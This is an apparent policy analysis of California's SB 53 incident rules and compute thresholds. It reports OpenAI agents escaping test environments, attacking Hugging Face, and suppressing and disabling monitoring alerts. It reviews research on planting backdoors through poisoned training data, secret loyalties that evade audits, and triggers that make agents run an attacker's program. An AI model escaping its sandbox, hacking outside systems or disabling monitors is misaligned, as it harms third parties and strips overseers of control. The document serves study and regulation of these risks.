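Deception of the developer is the one kind of incident that requires no injury. The Act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's models were being evaluated for hacking ability, not willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't settle the question. But the models may not have used "deceptive techniques" at all, since exploiting an unknown software flaw is more like picking a lock than lying. Cheating on a test is more obviously deceptive, but the Act covers deception that subverts controls or monitoring, and a false test score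 may do neither. The episode would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. The state implicitly rejected this category too when it concluded that nothing was reportable.

A later discovery seems closer to the definition. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI, and the risk was high enough, the company would have had to report it even though nobody was hurt. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported it, because the Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, in annual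 reports starting in January 2027.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a training total for any of the models involved, so it isn't possible to show that every one of them exceeded 10^26 operations. If none did, SB 53 would only have encouraged the company to report, whatever the harm. But even a threshold of 10^25 would not have changed the state's answer, because there was no injury. The federal FRONTIER Act could require a report of a similar break-in by a frontier model, even though it keeps the 10^26 figure, because it counts a loss of control whether or not it hurts anyone.

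The incident rules are not limited to released models. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Even if both models had already been on sale in July, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the break-in, because it caused no injury. The legislature did have released models partly in mind, since one of its findings presents incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but the operative text is broader.

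The model's stage of development matters more for what OpenAI had to do before the incident. OpenAI didn't have to publish a transparency report on a prototype it hadn't deployed, but it did need a framework describing how it managed risks from internal use, including the risk that a model would get around oversight. The Act doesn't define internal use, so a company might argue that testing a prototype counts as development rather than use.

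On 22 August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could defeat other companies' security and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Such a duty might have prevented the break-in or helped detect it sooner. But the proposal, as Diario TI describes it, would not have changed the definition of a reportable incident.

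Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, blames the decision to replace the earlier bill with a narrower law. SB 1047 used the same compute figure of 10^26 and added a minimum training cost, so he isn't objecting to that figure either.

Governor Newsom's panel published its review of the state's AI safety rules on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links the review to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The review proposes wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would address the harm requirement and the lack of duties before release. It also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. These might extend the law to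 developers below the compute threshold, but they don't explain why OpenAI had nothing to report. According to CalMatters, none of the recommendations changes the 10^26 figure. The review is therefore not evidence that the compute threshold let the break-in through.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues also treat which companies to cover and how to handle information about incidents as separate design questions. They conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

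Even a better definition would leave some doubt about when a company has to report. Under SB 53, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but Mondaq's guide points out that the Act doesn't define that word. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. If alerts sat unread for a month, the company could argue that it didn't discover the incident until somebody read them. New York's reasonable-belief test leaves less room for that argument.

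Press accounts of the lawsuit mention no claim under SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can seek penalties under it. CBS News reports that he is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a legal doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. He calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter partly supports this, reporting that Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

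The general laws Bonta is using have no compute threshold and don't depend on whether a model has been released. They also let him seek more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls a nuisance. But such a lawsuit starts after something has gone wrong and become known, and here the state could read about the break-in because OpenAI chose to announce it.

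## How flaws can enter a model early and survive later training

Unlike a break-in, a flaw that enters a model through its training data may never come to anyone's attention. The case for starting disclosure duties sooner, or extending them to smaller models, rests on four premises:

1. A flaw can enter a model cheaply and early, before any disclosure law applies.
2. It survives later training.
3. Later tests may miss it.
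4. Disclosure at the time would have helped somebody find or fix it.

The argument for early reporting depends on four claims: a flaw can enter a model early, it can survive later training, later tests can miss it, and a report written at the time would have mentioned it. If later training removes the flaw, it hardly matters when the flaw entered. If later tests reliably find it, transparency duties can begin after those tests. If a report written at the time wouldn't have mentioned it, requiring that report would only have produced paperwork.

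### Who has made the argument

Nobody seems to have made the whole argument in print. Banerjee and Aarne come closest in *AI Integrity* (2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that attackers can plant harmful behaviour through training data and that the usual tests are unlikely to find it. They want developers to examine a model at every checkpoint, not only when it is finished, and to keep signed records of each version.

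But Banerjee and Aarne apply this only to frontier systems. They explicitly leave out models with much smaller budgets, to avoid burdening research that they think poses little risk. They recommend that the US government organise exercises to attack developers' defences, write voluntary security standards, set up a centre for sharing information about threats, and fund research, but they do not ask for public disclosure.

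A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. Some research on secret loyalties counts against the fourth premise. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer states openly, but that secret ones are designed to escape it and need technical solutions. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that companies track all their training data in records that nobody can secretly alter. These records would preserve evidence from the earliest stages of training for auditors, though not for the public.

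Most of the evidence for the four premises therefore comes from research on a different question, whether an attacker can corrupt a model at all.

### Planting a flaw

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that a model learns an unwanted behaviour. Often that behaviour is a backdoor, which stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called a trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training.

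A hundred documents had no clear effect, but 250 worked in models of every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the rise was above 200 at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the same model.

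By the usual formula, training the largest model took:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (260 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP

This amount of compute is a fifth of the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and about a five-thousandth of the American threshold. At the chip prices given earlier, it would cost $28,000 to $42,000. The developer does the training, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for it.

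Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set, but a real attacker has to get documents through the developer's collection and filtering. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that this is feasible. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the dataset that Zhang and colleagues worked from, so the altered text could make up about 0.28% of the total.

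Filters make poisoning harder. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned material, an attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 250,000 documents instead of 250. As they stress, this would still be only about 0.0003% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, though planting that many documents is much more work. A language model could write them cheaply, but the attacker would have to place them on sites that developers collect from without anyone spotting the pattern. An intelligence agency might manage that, but it is probably beyond a lone amateur.

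One case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get around the model's safety restrictions. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and they cite no independent confirmation. If the account is right, the flaw entered a widely used model far below the American threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train.

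### From small models to large ones

A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations normally starts with fresh parameters, so a flaw in a poisoned small model can carry over only if the company reuses that model's parameters, data or output. These experiments therefore do not show that the largest models are compromised.

The result may also not hold at 10^26 operations. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, the number of documents needed stayed roughly constant while training compute grew by a factor of about 470. Training with 10^26 operations would take 5,000 times as much compute as the largest of those experiments, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size.

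More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer one fixed phrase with another, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. With the same training method, a loyalty that depended on the meaning of a conversation took about 60,000 examples, and the model showed it only about 70% of the time. They were fine-tuning an existing model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to pre-training.

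If 250 documents turn out to be enough to poison a model of any size, that doesn't obviously support a lower threshold. An attacker could then poison a model trained with 10^26 operations directly, without using a small model, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois would already cover that model. But California doesn't require developers to discuss training data in their safety reports. The figure of 2 × 10^22 reflects what researchers had the resources to test, so it isn't evidence that the danger begins at that size or is confined to it.

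### What later training does to a planted behaviour

Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiments that tracked the effects of poisoned data from pre-training through to a finished chatbot. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and planted four behaviours in separate models. Three needed a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the private text in a prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, favouring a particular product or a false fact, needed none. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers.

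Three of the four behaviours measurably survived later training. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive, although its trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent.

That exception contrasts with the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training failed to remove backdoors. They had planted the backdoors after pre-training, using a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their own models were too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly. Another possible reason is that safety training directly trains a model to refuse harmful requests but not to respond sensibly to a meaningless trigger.

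Souly and colleagues tested how a backdoor holds up under more pre-training on clean text, but they did not test post-training. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once this backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, and it slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they drew no general rule from only three mixtures.

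A full training run for that model takes about 142,000 steps, so 1,700 steps is little more than 1% of it. If clean training had continued to the end, the backdoor might have disappeared, or its decline might have levelled off. In practice, the poison could also be scattered through the whole dataset, leaving no long stretch of clean pre-training.

The most worrying evidence on persistence comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The poison, which was only in the pre-training data, was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

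Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that might occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. They let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompts on which it issued the harmful command at least once. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and the ordinary trigger, the largest model issued the command on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, so clean training in the later stages made almost no difference. With the rare trigger, the figure after the third stage was only 10.5%.

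Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts favours the attacker. An attack with only an 8% chance of working on each attempt would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in use may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The amount of poison was also large. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, far more than a few planted pages. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger, and the backdoor survived but was weak. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and with twenty times as much poison it did so on 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably noise.

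| Experiment | Largest model and its data | Training compute | Poisoned share | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.1% | Three of four behaviours survived post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.00016% | Not tested on this model; clean pre-training weakened another backdoor in Pythia |
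| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.1% | Survived on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, 10.5% with the rare one |

No one has yet shown that a small amount of poison can reliably plant a dangerous behaviour that survives later training. Souly and colleagues used very little poison, but the behaviour they planted was trivial. Hu and colleagues made a dangerous behaviour last, but reliably only with a lot of poison. A test that planted a dangerous behaviour in a much larger model with a few hundred documents, then put the model through full post-training, would be more relevant to the systems that frontier laws cover.

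The effect of model size is also unsettled. With the ordinary trigger, Hu and colleagues' final figures rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Three sizes, all small by current standards, are weak evidence for that. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size for only one of the behaviours they tested, prompt leaking. Large developers often add a middle stage of training on higher-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

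### Whether later tests find it

Ordinary performance tests do little to reveal such flaws. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The finished agents also did not issue the harmful command on a standard set of test tasks when the trigger was absent.

An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour has a better chance of finding it, but much depends on how much access the developer allows. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, summarised by Lamerton and Roger, one group trained models to have hidden objectives, and others tried to find them with different amounts of access. Under realistic conditions, simply asking the model never worked. Some auditors could recover the objectives by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

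Lamerton and Roger tested black-box auditing, in which auditors can only converse with a model. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit a particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and almost never in others.

The auditors used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. Across seven versions of the models, none of 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty when the auditors didn't know which politician was involved, even if they knew what triggered it. Once they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty 7% to 17% of the time in the four main versions and at most 3% of the time in the other three, where the researchers had diluted the poisoned data.

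An auditor could try every likely name, but with 1,000 people or organisations, 100 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would need 2 million conversations. It would also produce false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor all the details, even the unmodified version of the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations.

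These results raise doubts about one kind of audit, but they don't prove that hidden loyalties are undetectable. The automated tests used only 20 conversations per setting, and the loyalty was harder to find because it often failed to appear in unfamiliar conversations. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine the models' internals, but they point to earlier work in which simple tests of internal activity detected planted backdoors.

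They also planted the loyalty by fine-tuning, not through web data. If their training conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 1.6 × 10^19 operations, which would cost a few tens of dollars. Doing this to a company's own model would be cheap, but Banerjee and Aarne note that companies get most post-training data from private sources, so it would usually require inside access.

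Inspecting the data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. A company checking a modest fine-tuning dataset could investigate every conversation that got the top rating.

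The same method would work poorly on the earlier example of 300 planted pages in a collection of 15 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a page, the collection has 15 billion pages, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss all the planted ones. If a checker read every page and wrongly flagged one clean page in 10,000, it would raise 1.5 million false alarms and catch at most 300 planted pages. Banerjee and Aarne also describe recent research in which an AI checker failed to remove poisoned data even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

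### Flaws that come from upstream

A flaw in another organisation's dataset, model or generated text can arise early in the supply chain even if it reaches a large model late in training.

The simplest way for a flaw to enter a model is through a shared dataset. The persistence experiments drew their clean text from FineWeb and Dolma, public collections that anyone can use for training. A poisoned page in such a collection can reach both small and large models. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues that found planted content could enter realistic systems for collecting web pages. But once one developer finds a bad page, every other user of the collection can look for it.

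An open base model can pass on a flaw through its parameters. Suppose a small laboratory releases a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, and another company fine-tunes it on clean data. The experiment suggests the backdoor could survive. The combined training compute would be around 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which is below every threshold in these laws, so they would not require either firm to publish anything.

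A flaw in a small model matters to larger developers if they use the model as a component. A company might turn it into a training-data filter or a safety classifier, which screens requests or answers for dangerous content. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker who weakens a data filter can get poisoned data past it and into the training of a much larger model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether backdoors survive the training used to build safety classifiers. This route is plausible, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it from start to finish.

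Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, may pass on flaws even when those outputs seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to act obsessed with cats, for example, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats, and the student sometimes showed the same preference. This happened reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the researchers also found it in an open model with 7 billion parameters.

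Such an experiment needs very little compute. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^17 operations, a few millionths of the European Commission's 10^23 threshold.

But Banerjee and Aarne note that the effect occurs only if teacher and student come from the same base model. A model with 4 billion parameters and one with 400 billion normally don't, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a small company's model could pass a hidden trait to a giant one. The experiment is more relevant to a developer that uses one version of its own model to write training data for the next.

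The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer that retrains all of a model's parameters might avoid the problem. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this explanation applies to its models.

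A student model trained on a teacher model's output may copy visible flaws in it, such as insecure code. The teacher's compute would be a poor measure of this influence. A model with 4 billion parameters could write 100 billion tokens with about 8 × 10^20 operations. Training it and generating the text would together use about 0.003% of a budget of 10^26 operations, but the text would make up 0.7% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

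The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature, addressed distillation by covering smaller models derived from large ones. That clause dealt with abilities passed from a large model to a smaller one, and would not have covered a small model that passes its flaws to a larger one.

### Whether a public report would expose sabotage or an accident

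Sabotage raises a problem for the fourth premise. If an outsider planted the flaw, an honest report would probably not mention it, as in the example of the 300 planted pages. An insider who planted it has a strong reason to hide it, and might be senior enough to approve the report. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers give nobody, including executives, unchecked access to the training process. Such a rule could stop an insider even where a disclosure duty would not.

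Publishing too much detail about training data could help an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their data filters secret, because someone who knows how a filter works can write poisoned data that passes it. A public list of data sources would reveal less, but it would still show an attacker where to plant material.

A disclosure duty is more useful once a company has found sabotage. Banerjee observes in a separate essay that victims are reluctant to reveal that their systems were compromised. A legal duty could get them to disclose it anyway, which would warn other developers that use the same data. California's current law often wouldn't do this, even for the largest models, because of its injury requirement.

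It is also unclear how many saboteurs would target small models. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argues that an attacker would gain nothing from a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, and would wait for one capable of something like staging a coup. A model that capable would probably be large enough for frontier laws to cover. The argument is weaker for simpler backdoors, since even Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent could run an attacker's program on someone's computer. An attacker also has reason to plant web pages early if they hope developers will collect them for a later model.

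A developer might also introduce a flaw by accident, with nobody trying to hide it, by including a bad data source, labelling examples wrongly or training on the output of a model with an unnoticed quirk. There is less evidence about how accidental flaws persist, because the poisoning researchers all planted theirs on purpose. Even in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, which is probably the closest to an accident, the researchers chose the teacher model's trait.

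Accidental flaws may be easier to find than backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne point out that evaluators can detect a broad political bias by asking many political questions, because the bias doesn't depend on a trigger. Many accidental flaws probably also show up in ordinary use, and a duty to test for them and publish the results might expose them sooner. But an accidental flaw that appears only in rare circumstances could be as hard to find as a backdoor.

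In both cases, a public report on a model's origins can help people outside the company once someone finds a problem. Suppose a small company reports that it trained its model on a particular web collection and on text from a named teacher model. If researchers later find a flaw in the teacher, users who have read the report will know to check the company's model for it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, so that they can trace such problems.

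## Capable models trained below the threshold

A model with no hidden flaws can still be dangerous because it is capable. A threshold of 10^26 operations rests on the assumption that such a model will also be large. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026, when he wrote on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. He said that these included some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he explained that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms and not just from more computing.

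A developer can get more capability from the same training compute by using better methods, training on a stronger model's answers, or letting the finished model compute for longer before it replies.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article the same day that also put most of the year's Claude models below 10^26. He was the first author of the 2020 paper behind the 6ND formula, which gives him some authority on compute as a measure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan now considers total training compute a far worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss, the model's prediction error after the first stage of training. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, even if it didn't deliberately slow its research.

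In his post, McCandlish named no models and gave no accounting method. He later said the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). It is still unclear whether he counted the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU includes.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates like his are uncertain. He had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks that several of them were probably below 10^26.

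The statement doesn't establish which releases each law covers. If Anthropic has trained one model above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer under California law and has duties regardless of the size of its other models.

McCandlish speaks for Anthropic, which could benefit from the figure. The company has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25, and a reputation for efficient training is good for business. But he accepts that the disclosure helps competitors, and he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. Nobody seems to have checked the figure independently, but an earlier disclosure is consistent with it. In 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction that the programmer Simon Willison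 quotes. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier, $30 million buys about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic added that its future models would be much bigger, but a model trained with four times as much compute would still have been below 10^26.

A lower compute threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable as a loss of control, because the break-in injured nobody. This weakens one of McCandlish's arguments, reported by IT之家, that reliance on the compute threshold left the break-in outside regulation.

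### Better methods and a fixed threshold

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. That amount falls when developers find a better model design, choose more useful training data or adjust the parameters in fewer wasted steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) aimed to separate this progress from growth in compute, which was easier to see at the time. The paper cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or roughly eightfold a year.

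If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = log(10) / log(r)

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 to match in about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same drop will take about 1.3 years.

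In the illustration from Anthropic's scaling policy, the ordinary pace is threefold. The true rate is uncertain, partly because tests of ability go out of date. A benchmark that was hard two years ago may now be too easy to separate good models from better ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting many benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

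The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. This is the relevant rate for a fixed threshold because it determines how soon a smaller model can do what only a covered one could do before. But the 60-fold estimate is doubtful. A reply in the post's discussion, apparently from its author, says the results span a very wide interval and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much. For one group of models, the estimate was 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000-fold, even after an influential model was removed.

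The table applies three rates to a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 10^25 | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The rate in the last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend, because it implies that a start-up could match a $139 million model two years later for about $40,000. A short burst at that rate is more plausible, for example when many developers adopt the same improvement at once.

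Even the slowest rate matters over the life of a law. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure a little over three years before McCandlish's post. If efficiency improved threefold a year over that period, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train at the start would have taken about 3 × 10^24 at the end, roughly the compute DeepSeek used for V3. At sixfold a year, it would have taken about 4 × 10^23. When California's legislature adopted the figure in 2025, it already corresponded to a more capable model than it had two years earlier.

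The rate of improvement could also rise. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Pachocki compares this with mathematics, where OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results soon after the company upgraded to a better model. OpenAI has an interest in this forecast, and it attributes only a smaller part of its own recent acceleration to automation. But if AI does take over more of the research, past rates will be a poor guide to how long a threshold lasts.

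### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, can make the small model more capable without the developer inventing a better method. When the answers include the reasoning behind them, the small model learns from solutions it could not have produced itself. It also avoids much of the compute the larger model needed to learn from raw text.

Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 400 billion parameters for each token. It writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on them. The two steps require:

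- 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write the text
- 6 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train the student

California would count only the second figure. The EU would count both, for a total of 9.8 × 10^23, which is less than a tenth of its threshold for systemic risk. The teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's total in either place, even though that training used about 200 times as much compute as the two steps together.

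A student usually remains weaker than its teacher, at least across the full range of tasks, so distillation is mainly a way to follow the frontier cheaply. Somebody has to train the teacher first, and if the teacher is a covered model, its developer may already have published an assessment of its dangerous abilities. But that assessment doesn't show which abilities the student has picked up, or whether the student's developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests.

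Estimates of catch-up progress include distillation as well as better methods, because both reduce the compute needed to match an older model. A simple comparison of compute and test scores can't separate the two, which makes future progress harder to predict. If the largest developers stopped making progress, their methods would still spread, but followers would soon run out of stronger models to distill from.

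The gap between leaders and followers is already short in some fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.

That lag measures ability, and a published score is not enough to work out a model's training compute. But a simple example shows how much room the American threshold leaves for open models. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and train it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many:

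6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The model would fall below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would have to be trained on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Its developer could double the training data and add a long period of reinforcement learning without coming close to it.

### Computing for longer before answering

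Training compute is a one-time total, but a model also uses compute every time it answers. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, in which the model tries an approach, checks it and starts again if it fails. These models can generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving an answer.

At 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 3.7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If reasoning before the answer brings the total to 50,000 tokens, the model uses a hundred times as many operations, about 3.7 × 10^15. Its parameters and the training compute counted toward the legal threshold are the same in both cases.

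In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses in response to OpenAI publishing its own. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use, so it helps show how much ability developers add after pretraining. The table pairs OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, as 机器之心 reports them.

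| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. The models in the middle rows, o1 and o3, are reasoning models. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but scored well below o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

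These figures don't prove that a compute threshold would miss the improvement, because loss and compute are different measures, and the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3 counts towards a model's total under both California's and the EU's rules. Only the extra computation at the time of use is entirely excluded. The scores combine the effects of the reinforcement learning and this extra computation, and a regulator would need the developers' own records to separate them.

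A rule that classifies a model before release can't easily account for the computation used when the model runs. The developer knows how much training it has planned, but customers may decide how long the model works on a problem. They can run an open-weight model thousands of times on the same task and keep the best attempt. Each run costs money, so this helps a wealthy attacker more than a poor one.

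Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* anticipated this problem in January 2025. He argued that laws about to take effect around the world assumed that larger pre-training leads to more capable models, while evidence was growing that this approach might be reaching its limits and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the second half of his argument. The best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing alone can't show that they caused it.

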